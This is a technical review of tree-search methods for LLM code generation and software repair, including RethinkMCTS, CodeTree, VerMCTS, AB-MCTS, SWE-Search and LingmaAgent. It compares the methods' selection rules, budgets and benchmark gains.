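Rewriting a program can leave its flaw in place if the plan behind it is wrong. *RethinkMCTS* (Li, Xia and colleagues, 2024) searches over plans instead of programs. Each node adds a thought, one step of reasoning in plain language. The model then writes a complete program from the thoughts on the path so that the public tests can run.

At each expansion the model proposes up to three thoughts and rates how reasonable each one is. The ratings serve as the prior in a variant of PUCT. The score is the share of public tests passed, and backup keeps the maximum. Once a program passes every public test, its score becomes 0.8 plus 0.2 times the model's rating of the program, which helps distinguish between programs that pass all the public tests.

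If a program fails a test, RethinkMCTS divides it into blocks of code without branches. It runs the failing test, records the variables after each block and asks the model which block went wrong. The model uses its answer to rewrite the newest thought. In the example, "sort the distinct values and return the second-to-last" might become "return None if there are fewer than two distinct values, and otherwise return the second-to-last". The new thought replaces the old one, so everything below it in the tree builds on the corrected plan. LATS leaves the faulty attempt on the path and adds a comment about it. RethinkMCTS doesn't rewrite earlier thoughts, because their values come from programs that followed the old wording.

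Rewriting thoughts improved programs throughout the tree, raising their pass rate on public tests from 10.0% to 15.6% on introductory APPS problems and from 48.3% to 53.3% on HumanEval. Detailed feedback mattered more when there were few tests. Replacing the block analysis with ordinary error messages and wrong outputs lowered accuracy on HumanEval from 89.1% to 86.6%, but made less difference on APPS, where the search could run half of all the tests. Li, Xia and colleagues also found that, with the same number of rollouts, searching over thoughts worked better than searching over tokens, lines or whole programs.

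### An agent in place of UCT

In *CodeTree* (Li, Le and colleagues, 2024), a language model reads the programs and chooses where to search next. Different prompts give the model four roles. The thinker proposes strategies and decides how many are worth trying, the solver turns a strategy into a program, and the debugger revises programs that fail. The critic gives each program two scores from 1 to 5, one for how close its outputs are to the expected ones and one for how well it carries out its strategy. It then chooses whether to refine the program, abandon it or accept it as the answer.

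The critic also examines programs that pass all the public tests, since they may still fail the hidden ones. On one HumanEval problem, it rejected such a program and suggested a change. The original failed the hidden tests, and the revised version passed them.

With GPT-4o on CodeContests, CodeTree solved 43.0% of problems. Without its critic, it solved 35.8% when searching in a fixed breadth-first order and 36.4% when searching depth-first. Trying more strategies helped more than revising each one repeatedly. In a separate comparison, also without the critic, five strategies with one round of revision solved 39.4%, while deeper searches solved 36% to 37%.

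Some of the critic's benefit comes from checking programs that have already passed the public tests, rather than from guiding the search. With GPT-4o-mini, CodeTree solved 94.5% of HumanEval problems. Removing either this check or the critic's ability to abandon weak branches lowered the share to 91.5%. Independent sampling could also use the critic's check to choose among its programs, but the sampling baseline in *CodeTree* used only the public tests.

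### What the gains are measured against

The main result for most of these systems compares a search that generates many programs with a model that generates one. The table adds two tougher comparisons where the papers report them. "Refinement" means repeated revision without a search tree, usually by Reflexion, which revises one program using test results and written reflections. All figures are percentages of problems solved.

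| System | Model and benchmark | One attempt | Independent samples | Refinement | Tree search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LATS | GPT-4, HumanEval | 80.1 | not reported | 91.0 | 92.7 |
| RethinkMCTS | GPT-3.5-turbo, HumanEval | 70.12 | not reported | 81.09 | 89.02 |
| RethinkMCTS | GPT-4o-mini, HumanEval | 87.20 | not reported | 90.85 | 94.51 |
| LSR-MCTS | GPT-4, CodeContests | 12.5 | not reported | 13.7 | 16.2 |
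| GIF-MCTS | Llama 3 70B, APPS competition | not reported | 23.2 | 25.1 | 28.3 |
| CodeTree | GPT-4o, CodeContests | 20.6 | 32.7 | 41.8 | 43.0 |

LATS gained 12.6 points over a single attempt but only 1.7 points, or about three problems, over Reflexion. CodeTree's corresponding gains were 22.4 points and 1.2 points, or two problems. In both cases, revision with feedback but no tree produced nearly all of the improvement. RethinkMCTS has a clearer lead, of 13 problems with GPT-3.5-turbo and six with GPT-4o-mini. The method that scored closest to it on HumanEval, at 84.15% and 93.29% with those models, also searches a tree of thoughts but doesn't feed test failures back to the model.

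The budgets in the first four rows don't match. RethinkMCTS ran for 16 rollouts, each of which can involve several thoughts, programs and analyses, while the refinement method in the GPT-3.5-turbo row stopped after ten rounds of debugging. GIF-MCTS and CodeTree are better comparisons because every method that makes repeated attempts gets 20 programs, though this count leaves out the extra tokens that CodeTree's critic and thinker use. CodeTree beats independent sampling by 10.3 points in its paper's results. The text of *CodeTree* gives this advantage as 22.4%, but that is the gap to a single attempt.

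GIF-MCTS used the grading tests as its reward, with none held out, and counted a problem as solved if any of the 20 programs passed them all. Its 28.3% therefore isn't comparable with the usual pass@1. The refinement baseline, WorldCoder, had the same advantage. WorldCoder uses a bandit rule to choose which program in a pool to revise, without building a tree. GIF-MCTS scored 3.2 points higher, but each score has a standard error of 1.4, so this is weak evidence that the tree itself helped. Its 5.1-point lead over independent samples is more convincing.

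Tree search sometimes solved fewer problems than simpler methods. With the small model Llama-3.1-8B, CodeTree solved 12.1% of CodeContests problems, compared with 15.2% for independent sampling, probably because the model was too weak to act as a reliable critic. When Li, Xia and colleagues ran LATS with GPT-3.5-turbo on 100 competition problems from APPS, it solved seven, while a single attempt per problem solved nine.

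All these models date from 2023 and 2024, and even then HumanEval left little room for improvement. A single attempt by GPT-4o-mini solved all but 21 of the 164 problems. Newer work such as *ReMCTS* (2026), which also combines reflection with tree search, has stricter controls, including comparisons with varied sampling, reflection along a single path, and tree search without reflection.

### Proof checkers and unfinished programs

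All the systems described so far have to complete a program before they can test it. If the test fails, the error may be in the part the search had already chosen or only in the ending added to test it. *VerMCTS* (Brandfonbrener, Henniger and colleagues, 2024) avoids this problem by using languages whose checkers can reject an unfinished program.

In Dafny, a programmer writes a specification alongside the code, for example that a factorial is always positive, and a verifier checks that the code meets it. Coq is a proof assistant in which the programmer builds a proof command by command, with less automatic help. With either tool, if the verifier finds an error in the first part of a program, adding more text at the end can't remove it. The search can therefore discard that part and all its possible continuations without generating them.

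A node in VerMCTS is a partial program. After selecting one, the search prompts the model for more text, a line at a time in Dafny or a command at a time in Coq, until the verifier can judge the result. For a Dafny definition of arithmetic expressions, the opening `datatype Expr =` scores 0 because there is too little to judge. Adding a first case, `| Const(val: int)`, raises the score to +1. When the new text scores +1, the search adds it to the tree as a new child. If it scores −1, the search adds no node and backs up −1 to the ancestors. The search stops when a complete program passes the verifier.

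The two verdicts aren't equally informative. A rejection is final, but +1 means only that the verifier has found no error yet. If V* is the best value reachable from a partial program (+1 if some continuation succeeds and −1 if none does), the score v satisfies

v ≥ V*

for the text just added. When the verifier rejects the text, both sides equal −1, and when it accepts, v is already at its maximum. The score is therefore an optimistic estimate that never undervalues a promising start. There is one exception in the algorithm: it also returns −1 if it reaches its length limit before the verifier can judge, even though the text might have been fine.

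If each node had a fixed number of children, this search could get stuck, because the model might need many tries to get one difficult line right. VerMCTS gives every node an extra "widen" child with a starting value of 0 and a low prior. When the search selects this child, the model writes another alternative at that point. The search therefore spends few samples on easy lines and can keep trying on hard ones. In the Dafny experiments, the trees grew deep first and widened later.

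Brandfonbrener and colleagues wrote 15 problems, nine in Dafny and six in Coq. One requires a binary search tree, a function that inserts a value, and proofs that the new tree contains the value and is still correctly ordered. A model could otherwise pass by proving something easier than the task requires, so the grading adds a statement, hidden from the model, that follows only from the intended result. All methods used the same 34-billion-parameter version of CodeLlama and had the same limit on generated tokens, which makes the comparison fairer than giving each method the same number of rollouts.

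With 5,000 tokens per run, VerMCTS had an average success rate across the problems over 30 percentage points higher than repeated sampling of whole programs. Its success rate was about four times as high on Dafny, and repeated sampling solved no Coq problems within the budget. A conventional MCTS that completed each program before checking it came second, ahead of repeated sampling, and Reflexion came last. Tree search therefore helped somewhat on its own, but checking unfinished programs helped more.

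The test suite is small, and Brandfonbrener and colleagues tuned every method on one of its Dafny problems. Four of the 15 problems were not solved by any method within 5,000 tokens. The token budget also excludes the verifier's running time. Dafny's verifier checks a whole function at once, so feedback can arrive late. In one of their examples, the verifier can reject an incorrect clause near the top of a function only after the model has written the rest. Coq checks every command, but a partial proof can pass each check and earn the verifier's +1 without ever leading to a complete proof.

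## How has the UCT rule been altered, and does the rule matter?

VerMCTS needed an extra "widen" child because its selection rule could rank only the children that already existed. Other systems have changed the rule itself by weighting the exploration bonus with the model's probabilities, adding terms for depth or past errors, or replacing the formula with random draws from a probability distribution.

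### The altered formulas

The table below includes two systems not mentioned earlier. SWE-Search applies tree search to an agent that fixes bugs in a software repository. *AdverMCTS* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses one tree to search for programs and another to search for tests that expose mistakes in those programs.

N, N(a), Q(a) and P(a) mean the same as in the standard rules, and *d* is the child's depth in the tree.

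| System | Selection score | Constants |
|---|---|---|
| Standard UCT | Q(a) + C · √(ln N / N(a)) | C = 1.41 |
| PG-TD | Q(a) + w · P(a) · √(ln N) / (1 + N(a)), with w = ln((N + 11) / 10) + c | c = 4 |
| AdverMCTS | Q(a) + c · P(a) · √N / (1 + N(a)) | c = 4 |
| ReMCTS | Q(a) + C · √(ln(N + 1) / (N(a) + 1)) + 0.4 · confidence − 0.6 · risk | C = 1.4 |
| SWE-Search | Q(a) + C · √(ln N / N(a)) + b · e^(−k(d − 1)) − g · √d | C = 1.41, b = 200 |

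AdverMCTS uses ordinary PUCT. PG-TD's rule looks similar but has √(ln N) where PUCT has √N, so its bonus for rarely visited children grows much more slowly. In the earlier example of the second-largest value, the model gave a prior of 5% to the branch that removes duplicates, and the first program there scored 0. Suppose the best programs under the other two branches score 0.7 and 0.6 and nothing improves. PG-TD's rule then returns to the 5% branch once the parent has about 12,500 visits with *c* = 2, about 3,500 with *c* = 4, or about 1,200 with *c* = 6. A search limited to 256 generations is unlikely to reach that many visits with any of these settings, so *c* mostly affects how the search divides its attempts among tokens to which the model already gives a reasonably high prior.

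Zhang and colleagues tried c = 2, 4 and 6 with GPT-2 on the introductory APPS problems. The pass rate was highest with c = 4, while the search explored too little with c = 2 and too much with c = 6. They then used c = 4 in their main comparison, which includes the same problems, so tuning gave their method, PG-TD, a small advantage there.

The exploration bonus matters more in PG-TD because, with maximum backup, later failures never lower a branch's value. Once a branch has scored well, the search moves away from it only if a sibling's bonus is large enough.

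The extra terms in *ReMCTS* come from reflections that the model writes when a program fails. Each reflection records the type of error, its symptom, cause and severity, and a hint for repairing it. The confidence term runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when recent errors on the branch were mild, the reward has been rising and the reflections contain repair hints. The risk term measures how closely those reflections resemble severe failures recorded anywhere in the search for that task. It compares word counts, so it may miss a match when two reflections describe the same bug in different words.

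Together these terms can raise a branch's score by as much as 0.4 or lower it by as much as 0.6. Unlike the exploration bonus, they don't automatically shrink as the branch gets more visits. A misleading resemblance to an old failure can therefore hold a branch back for a long time, although good test results will raise Q(a) and may outweigh the penalty.

SWE-Search adds a bonus and a penalty to the UCT rule, both of which depend only on depth. The bonus is largest near the root, which encourages the search to try different early steps. The penalty grows with depth, which discourages very long sequences of actions. How much either term matters depends on the scale of the scores.

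### Matching the bonus to the score

The usual constant of 1.41 assumes rewards between 0 and 1. The next table shows the size of the exploration term when the parent has 20 visits and the child has 1, with a prior of 1/3 for rules that use a prior.

| System | Range of Q(a) | Exploration term | Share of the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard UCT | 0 to 1 | 2.44 | 244% |
| PG-TD | 0 to 1 | 1.48 | 148% |
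| AdverMCTS | about 0 to 1 | 2.98 | 298% |
| ReMCTS | about 0 to 1 | 1.73 | 173% |
| SWE-Search | −100 to 100 | 2.44 | 1.2% |

In most of these systems, a child with one visit gets a bonus larger than the whole range of possible scores, so early selection is mainly exploration. The exception is SWE-Search, which prompts a language model to score each step from −100 to 100. If those scores enter the formula unscaled, a bonus of 2.4 points is too small to affect selection much.

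Suppose two siblings have one visit each and scores of 60 and 55. The search selects the child with 60, and if that average holds, it won't return to the other until the parent has roughly 300,000 visits. Rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the scores would be 0.8 and 0.775, and the search would return to the lower-scoring child after one more visit to the other. Raising C to 282 on the original scale would have the same effect. Without either change, the search is nearly greedy, even though a five-point difference in a model's rating may mean very little.

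The same problem occurs outside code. Wissow and Asai point out in *Scale-Adaptive Balancing of Exploration and Exploitation in Classical Planning* that UCB1 assumes rewards have known bounds shared by all siblings, and that earlier planning systems broke this assumption by using heuristic estimates as rewards.

SWE-Search's depth bonus is on a very different scale from its exploration term. With the published factor of 200, a node at depth 1 gets 200 extra points, as much as the whole range of the model's scores. If *k* were 1, the bonus would fall to 74 points at depth 2 and 27 at depth 3. But siblings have the same depth, so both depth terms cancel when a search moves down from the root and compares siblings at each level. They affect the choice only if the search compares nodes at different depths, and then they could easily outweigh the model's scores. Which terms drive selection therefore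 depends on which nodes the software compares and whether it rescales their values, as well as on the formula.

### Choosing between a new program and a revision

UCT needs a visit count for every option, but an unwritten program has none. Systems that search over whole programs therefore tend to fix the number of children in advance, as LATS does with five. *Wider or Deeper?* (Misaki, Inoue and colleagues, 2025) argues that this wastes one of the main strengths of language models, which is that they can keep producing different answers to the same prompt. An older technique, progressive widening, adds children as a node's visits increase, regardless of how good the existing children are.

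Adaptive branching MCTS (AB-MCTS) comes from the Japanese company Sakana AI. Every node holds a complete program and has an extra child called GEN. Selecting GEN at the root makes the model write a new program from scratch. Selecting it under an existing program makes the model revise that program using the test results of the program and its ancestors. The search can therefore add any number of children at any level.

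AB-MCTS chooses among options by Thompson sampling. For each option, it keeps a probability distribution over the score the option might produce next. It draws one random score from each distribution and takes the option with the highest draw. An option with a poor record occasionally gets a high draw, especially if the search has tried it only a few times, so exploration doesn't need a separate bonus.

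AB-MCTS-A (Beta), the simplest version for scores between 0 and 1, compares GEN with CONT, the option of continuing with any existing child. Each option starts with a Beta distribution, a standard distribution for quantities in that range, with both parameters set to 0.5. Every score *r* adds *r* to the first parameter and 1 − *r* to the second.

Suppose the model has written three programs from scratch, which scored 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3, and two revisions, which scored 0.8 and 0.7. At the root, GEN now has the distribution Beta(2, 2), with a mean of 0.5, and CONT has Beta(2, 1), with a mean of 0.67. The chance that GEN gets the higher draw is exactly 30%, so the search will probably continue with revisions. What happens next changes the odds:

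- If four more revisions keep the same average of 0.75, the chance of starting a new program falls to 23%.
- If four more revisions score only 0.5 each, it rises to 40%.

The search thus moves back towards new programs when revision stops working. This version also tends to build wide trees, because the search has to choose CONT at every level to go deeper. If it chose CONT 70% of the time, only 17% of searches would go five levels deep.

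Another version, AB-MCTS-M, fits a statistical model to the scores at each node:

score = μ + (quality of the child) + (noise)

A child and all its revisions share the same quality term, which varies between children with a standard deviation of σ. The noise varies from program to program. If the existing children differ greatly in quality, σ is large, and a new child might turn out much better than any of them. For example, suppose μ is 0.5 and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1. When σ is 0.2, the draw for a new child exceeds 0.8 about 9% of the time. When σ is 0.05, it does so only 0.4% of the time, so there is much less reason to start again. This flexibility requires fitting the model again, by simulation, at each selection step, while the Beta version needs only additions.

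Thompson sampling also makes it easier to run attempts in parallel. Its random draws can send several attempts to different parts of the tree at once, whereas UCT makes the same choice until a new score arrives, unless the programmer adds a workaround.

### Results at equal numbers of calls

Misaki and colleagues compared AB-MCTS with repeated sampling and with a UCT search that adds five children at each expansion. On CodeContests, each method used the public tests to score programs during the search, then submitted one program for the hidden tests. The budget was up to 128 model calls for GPT-4o and 512 for DeepSeek-V3.

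With GPT-4o, AB-MCTS-M solved more problems than repeated sampling and the UCT search at every budget tested. The Beta version did slightly better than AB-MCTS-M at 128 calls. With DeepSeek-V3, all the methods did about equally well at small budgets, and AB-MCTS did better than the others only after 64 calls.

AB-MCTS has a small lead over repeated sampling. Neurohive's article on the method, *TreeQuest Framework*, gives CodeContests scores at 128 calls of 40.6% for AB-MCTS and 37.9% for repeated sampling, a difference of four or five problems out of 165. On LiveCodeBench, the scores are 39.1% and 37.8%. The same number of calls can also take different amounts of computation, because a prompt for a revision includes earlier programs and their test results, while a prompt for a new program contains only the problem.

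AB-MCTS both changed the selection rule to Thompson sampling and removed the fixed number of children. Either change could explain the improvement over UCT, so the comparison doesn't show how much Thompson sampling contributed. A UCT search with progressive widening would have been a more informative baseline.

Differences among the versions of AB-MCTS suggest that the statistical assumptions have some effect. A third version, which uses a Gaussian distribution in place of the Beta, improved more slowly with DeepSeek-V3 but still beat both baselines. Its estimate for every option starts at 0, so a single score of 0.8 raises the estimate to 0.4, compared with 0.65 in the Beta version. These lower estimates may have slowed it down. Misaki and colleagues acknowledge that the starting assumptions can need tuning when scores vary widely between tasks, so AB-MCTS has a similar scale problem.

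Sakana AI's *Inference-Time Scaling and Collective Intelligence for Frontier AI* extends the method so that models from different companies can work together on one problem. It reports promising early results on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles.

### Regret is the wrong target

UCB1's goal of doing well on average can conflict with a programmer's need for a single success.

Suppose one approach to a problem always produces programs that pass 80% of the tests, but never a correct one. A second approach produces a correct program one time in ten and otherwise one that fails every test. As long as the second approach hasn't succeeded, UCT with C = 1.41 gives it only about seven of the first 100 attempts. Seven attempts have a 52% chance of finding a correct program. Splitting the 100 attempts evenly would raise that to 99.5%.

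A stricter reward fixes this, but maximum backup doesn't, because the risky approach has a maximum of 0 until it solves the problem. If fully correct programs score 1 and all others score 0, as in one version of Seed-CTS, the two approaches look equally good and UCT divides its attempts evenly. But the search can then no longer distinguish a program with one small bug from a useless one.

Simple regret, a measure from bandit theory, is closer to what programmers want because it counts only the quality of the final choice and ignores losses along the way. Lecture slides from the Czech Technical University list three suitable methods: uniform sampling, picking the current favourite with occasional random choices, and Sequential Halving. With eight approaches and 48 attempts, Sequential Halving gives each approach two attempts, then gives the best four another four attempts each, and finally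 gives the best two another eight each. According to the slides, UCB1 converges on the best option more slowly in theory than the method with occasional random choices, but it is fast in practice.

Simple regret still doesn't match the goal exactly, because it rewards finding the approach with the best average, which in the example never produces a correct program. Misaki and colleagues consider whether a search for the single best result should only explore. They conclude that with a limited budget it also needs to exploit what it has found, so they kept a tree search.

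### Deep trees

UCT also has a very poor worst case. *Bandit Algorithms for Tree Search* (Coquelin and Munos, 2007) constructs a tree in which the search can stop at any level and collect a reward. The reward gets smaller with each level down, except at the very bottom, where it is largest. Because UCT finds smaller rewards as it descends, it keeps going back to the top.

The regret in this tree can be as large as a tower of exponentials, e^(e^(e^...)), whose height grows in proportion to the depth of the tree. Even at a modest depth, UCT would take too long to find the best reward. The same lower bound applies to the rule in AlphaGo. Coquelin and Munos also analysed a version of UCT with a larger bonus, which reduces the worst-case regret to a double exponential in the depth.

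Programs can have this structure. A function full of special cases may pass eight of ten tests, and replacing it with a proper algorithm may make most of them fail until the last part is in place. But systems for code rarely have to work down the tree one step at a time to find a reward. When PG-TD evaluates a node, the language model writes the rest of the program, so the search can get the reward for a complete program long before it has expanded the nodes that lead to it. The worst case is a greater risk when the model seldom completes the right approach correctly.

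Shah, Xie and Xu (2020), in *Non-Asymptotic Analysis of Monte Carlo Tree Search*, found a different problem with the logarithm in UCT. UCB1's bonus assumes that a large error in an option's average quickly becomes very unlikely as the visits increase. In a tree, each child's average comes from another bandit that is still learning, and large errors die out more slowly. They proved that the search converges if the bonus grows as a power of the number of visits:

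Q(a) + C · N^(1/4) / √N(a)

This result gives some justification for the power of N in PUCT, though PUCT has a different formula and relies on a prior. PG-TD put the logarithm back, moving away from the form this result supports. The difference is modest at the budgets typical for code. As N rises from 16 to 256, √(ln N) grows by a factor of 1.4 and N^(1/4) by a factor of 2. Adjusting C could offset most of that difference.

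### Replacing the rule

The most direct way to find out whether the rule matters is to change only how a system selects nodes. Li and colleagues did this in the attacker, the part of AdverMCTS that writes tests.

Each node in the attacker's tree adds an idea for a test, such as trying an input of zero. The model then writes several inputs based on that idea, and the search runs them on a pool of programs that have passed all the public tests. An input earns a reward if the programs return different outputs, because at least one of them must then be wrong. The tree persists throughout the search, so the attacker can build on ideas that have already exposed mistakes.

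The table gives pass@1 with Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small open-weight model. Both benchmarks contribute 300 problems. The last row is a separate baseline that searches over thoughts in the same way but has no attacker.

| How the attacker searches | APPS | TACO |
|---|---|---|
| Tree with PUCT selection | 49.7 | 38.0 |
| Best-of-N, without a tree | 45.7 | 34.0 |
| Tree with random selection | 43.7 | 32.3 |
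| No attacker | 43.4 | 31.0 |

Replacing PUCT with random selection lowered the score on APPS by six points, or 18 problems, and the score on TACO by nearly as much. This removed almost all the benefit of having an attacker. Random selection also did slightly worse than writing tests without any tree, perhaps because it kept building on ideas that had failed to separate the programs. But the difference was only five or six problems on each benchmark, and random selection did better on TACO's medium problems.

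This is good evidence that a tree needs an informed selection rule. It is weaker evidence for PUCT in particular, because Li and colleagues didn't compare it with plain UCT, Thompson sampling or a greedy rule in this experiment. They also changed the rule only in the attacker's tree, so the result may not apply to the tree that searches for programs, which used PUCT throughout.

CodeTree outperformed a fixed search order, and LATS outperformed depth-first search. These results support the same conclusion, but less directly, because CodeTree's critic also evaluated finished programs and the LATS comparison used questions about Wikipedia rather than code.

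The memory experiments in *ReMCTS* have a similar limitation. The selection rule uses two kinds of memory, but the model also reads both when it writes the next program, so any benefit could come entirely from better prompts. Turning off the memory shared between branches lowered the share of problems solved by an average of 0.97 percentage points over 12 combinations of model, benchmark and feedback. The largest drop was from 74.24% to 69.56%, for Qwen3-8B on MBPP with visible tests. Turning off the memory of recent errors on the current branch made results worse in five combinations, better in three and no different in four.

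The trees in these experiments were also very small. ReMCTS ran for at most eight iterations and could stop after three if it found an acceptable program. Its trees averaged between 3 and 12 nodes, depending on the model and benchmark, with an average maximum depth of 1.2 to 1.6. The root is the only node available at the first iteration, so the rule could affect at most seven selections. Even a much better formula would therefore have little opportunity to change the result.

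## How does tree search work on a real repository?

The systems described so far write one short program from a description that contains everything they need. A bug report for a real project may be a few sentences about a repository with hundreds of files, and the fix is often a few lines in one of them. A language model therefore works as an agent, repeatedly choosing an action, such as searching the code or editing a file, and reading the result. The full sequence of actions and results is called a trajectory, and tree search lets the agent return to an earlier point in it after a mistake.

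Tests are also less useful here than on contest problems. A project's existing tests usually pass while the bug is present, since otherwise its developers would have noticed it. The search can't run the hidden tests that check the fix. The share of tests passed can therefore show that an edit broke something, but rarely that it solved the problem, so most repository searches rely on a language model for their scores.

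### One issue in SWE-Search

SWE-Search, first released in 2024, extends an open-source agent called Moatless Tools. Its agent can search for code, plan a change or edit a file. Each node of the tree is a state of the repository plus the history that led to it, and SWE-Search saves each state as a git commit.

An issue in Django, a Python framework for building websites, shows why going back matters. When a database field has a fixed list of choices, Django creates a method that returns the readable label of the current choice. According to the issue, developers could no longer replace this method with their own from version 2.2. *SWE-Debate* (Li, Gu and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that found the default method and settled on changing it. The fault was in another file, where Django attaches the method to a class and overwrites any version already there.

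SWE-Search might handle the issue as follows. The agent searches for the method's name, finds the default version, plans a change and makes the edit. The system then runs tests in a container, an isolated copy of the project's software environment, which show that a developer's own method still has no effect. A language model acting as the value function gives the new state a score of, say, −40 on a scale from −100 to 100. It also explains that the edit changes the default method, but Django still overwrites the developer's version.

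The low score lowers the values of the states above it. The selection rule, a version of UCT with extra terms for depth, then picks the state just before the edit. The software restores that state's commit, which removes the failed change but wouldn't undo changes to anything outside the repository's files. When the agent expands the state again, its prompt includes the explanation of what went wrong. The agent then looks for the code that attaches the method and adds a check so that Django doesn't replace an existing method. The tests pass, and the value function gives the new state a score of 90.

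The search can run for up to 100 iterations and collect up to five finished patches. Several instances of the model then debate which patch is best, and the system submits the winner.

### What the five points measure

SWE-Search tests tree search with five models on SWE-bench Lite. The baseline is a single run of the same agent without a tree. The table shows resolve rates in percent, followed by the relative gain calculated in two ways.

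| Model | One run | Tree search | Extra issues resolved | Gain as a share of the baseline | Gain as published |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 25.7 | 31.0 | 16 | 21% | 17% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 13.0 | 17.0 | 12 | 31% | 24% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 18.0 | 24.7 | 20 | 37% | 27% |
| DeepSeek-V2.5 | 16.3 | 21.0 | 14 | 29% | 22% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 13.6 | 17.7 | 12 | 29% | 23% |

The headline average improvement of 23% is calculated by dividing each gain by the score with search. Dividing by the baseline score, as is usual, gives about 29%. The absolute gain was about five percentage points, or 15 issues out of 300. The Llama result is uncertain because another table in the paper lists its score with search as 21.0%, which would raise its gain from 12 issues to 22.

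All five models improved, so the gain is probably real, but the comparison doesn't show that the tree caused it. The search had up to 100 iterations, while the baseline had one run. The search also received written criticism of its failed steps and could choose among several patches before submitting one.

The choice of patch alone could account for much of the gain. In SWE-Search, selecting the final patch by its value score picked a correct one 73% of the time, and the debate raised this to 84%. At these rates, a search with a pass@5 of 33.3% would resolve 24.3% of issues when choosing by value and 28.0% when choosing by debate, a gain of 3.7 points with no change to the tree.

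Separate runs also produce many correct patches without a tree. *Alibaba LingmaAgent* (Ma, Yang and colleagues, 2024) reports three runs of SWE-agent, a conventional agent that works through an issue in one pass. SWE-agent resolved 17.8% of SWE-bench Lite on average, but at least one of the three runs succeeded on 27.4% of issues. A selector that was right 84% of the time would raise the resolve rate to about 23%, a gain of just over five points. This estimate is rough, because SWE-Search's debate might be less accurate on another agent's patches, but the gain matches the average gain from the tree.

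A later rerun found a much smaller benefit. Li and colleagues ran several agents with the same model, DeepSeek-V3-0324, on SWE-bench Verified. SWE-Search resolved 35.4%, compared with 34.6% for Moatless Tools, a difference of four issues. SWE-agent and OpenHands, neither of which uses a search tree, both reached 38.8%. How an agent reads and edits files evidently mattered more here than whether it searched a tree. However, Li and colleagues couldn't set up SWE-Search's testing environment and ran it without one, so the search may have lacked test results that would have helped it.

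### Starting from a debated plan

SWE-Debate keeps SWE-Search's tree but tries to decide where the fault is before the search begins. In the Django example, that means comparing the default method with the code that attaches it, rather than starting with whichever one a keyword search finds first.

The system first builds a graph of the repository, with links between pieces of code that call, import or inherit from each other. A language model picks five names that appear in the issue, such as a class or an error. The system moves from each name to four relevant neighbours and follows the links for up to five steps. This gives 20 chains of code through which the fault might have spread. The system keeps the longest chain and the five that differ most from the others.

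Several instances of the model, each with a different prompt, then vote on the chains. Five instances each write a plan for fixing the code along the winning chain, read the other plans, and revise and defend their own. Another instance combines the results into one plan, which supplies the first branches of the search tree. The value function also uses the plan's reasoning when it assigns early scores.

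SWE-Debate resolved 41.4% of SWE-bench Verified, six points more than SWE-Search with the same model. Li and colleagues then removed parts of the system one at a time:

| Version | Resolve rate (%) |
|---|---|
| Full SWE-Debate | 41.4 |
| Without the debate | 37.2 |
| Without the plan for edits | 35.4 |
| With one chain instead of several | 31.4 |
| SWE-Search, for comparison | 35.4 |

Without the plan, the score falls to the same level as SWE-Search, so the earlier stages help the tree search only if they produce specific instructions. The version with only one chain resolved 20 fewer issues than SWE-Search, probably because a plan based on the wrong chain fills the top of the tree with edits in the wrong place, and the search then has to use steps moving away from them.

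SWE-Debate did not test a version without the tree search. The natural comparison would have been an agent that carried out the same debated plan in a single run, which might have done nearly as well. SWE-Debate's clearest result is in locating faults. On SWE-bench Lite, the file it ranked first was enough to cover the required changes for 81.7% of issues, compared with 67.0% for SWE-agent using the same model. On a smaller set of 75 issues, accuracy rose with longer chains to a peak of 86.7% at a depth of five, then fell slightly as the chains began to include unrelated code.

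### Searching for the code to change

LingmaAgent, which Alibaba built for its coding assistant, uses tree search only to find relevant code. The search never edits anything, so it can go back to an earlier node without undoing any changes.

The tree starts with the repository's own structure. Files contain classes, classes contain functions, and extra links show which functions call each other. One iteration works like this:

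1. **Selection.** The search uses UCT to choose a node, such as a file.
2. **Expansion.** It adds the child that shares the most keywords with the issue, according to BM25, a standard formula for ranking search results.
3. **Evaluation.** It keeps following the best keyword match down to a single class or function. A language model reads that code and rates from 1 to 10 how likely it is to need a change.
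4. **Backup.** The rating updates every node on the path. If it is at least 6, the search also adds the code that calls this function or that the function calls.

The last step lets the search reach code that shares no words with the issue. In the Django example, a keyword search favours the default method because its name resembles the one in the report. A link in the call graph could lead from that method to the code that attaches it. The search runs for up to 600 iterations or five minutes, after which the model summarises the most relevant code and suggests a fix. An ordinary agent then uses the summary to search further and write a patch.

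With GPT-4 Turbo, LingmaAgent resolved 64 of the 300 issues in SWE-bench Lite (21.3%), while SWE-agent with the same model resolved 54. It also cost more, at $3.99 per issue against $2.51. Ma and colleagues tested more variants than most papers in this area do:

| Version | Issues resolved |
|---|---|
| Neither search nor summary | 48 |
| Search without the summary | 53 |
| Full system, without call links | 59 |
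| Full system, 50 iterations | 59 |
| Full system, 200 iterations | 62 |
| Full system, 600 iterations | 64 |
| Full system, with feedback from running code | 83 |

The first 50 iterations accounted for 11 of the 16 extra issues resolved, and the next 550 for only five. Even those five may be due to chance, since three runs of the full system resolved 64, 60 and 65 issues. Searching for the code without summarising it resolved five more issues, and having the model summarise what it found resolved another 11.

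These experiments don't show that finding the code required MCTS. Ma and colleagues didn't test a simpler system in which the same model rates the 50 functions with the best keyword scores and summarises the highest-rated ones. The exploration bonus is also small relative to the model's scores, as in SWE-Search. Unless the software rescales the ratings, the bonus adds only about 1.7 points to a function with one visit when its parent has 20 visits.

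Running code helped more than the search did. In the last version in the table, the agent writes a short program that reproduces the bug, runs it after each patch and revises the patch if the bug remains. This resolved 19 more issues, while the search and summary together resolved 16 more.

In practical use, LingmaAgent resolved more issues when it located more faults. Working alone, it resolved 16.9% of 194 issues from Alibaba's own Java, JavaScript and TypeScript projects. On a random sample of 30 of these issues, engineers could step in a few times to correct its plan, searches or guess about the fault's location. With their help, the share of faults it located rose from 40.0% to 66.7%, and the share of issues resolved rose from 16.7% to 43.3%.

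However, finding the right place to edit is often not enough. On SWE-bench Lite, LingmaAgent changed the same function as the human developers on 49.3% of issues but resolved only 21.3%, so on at least 28% of issues it edited the right function but got the fix wrong.

### Searching over patches

*APRMCTS* (Hu, He and colleagues, 2025) focuses on this second problem. It searches for a patch to code already known to be faulty. The root of the tree is the original bug, and every other node is a complete patch that failed at least one test. To expand a node, the model analyses the failure, writes a new patch and reviews its own work.

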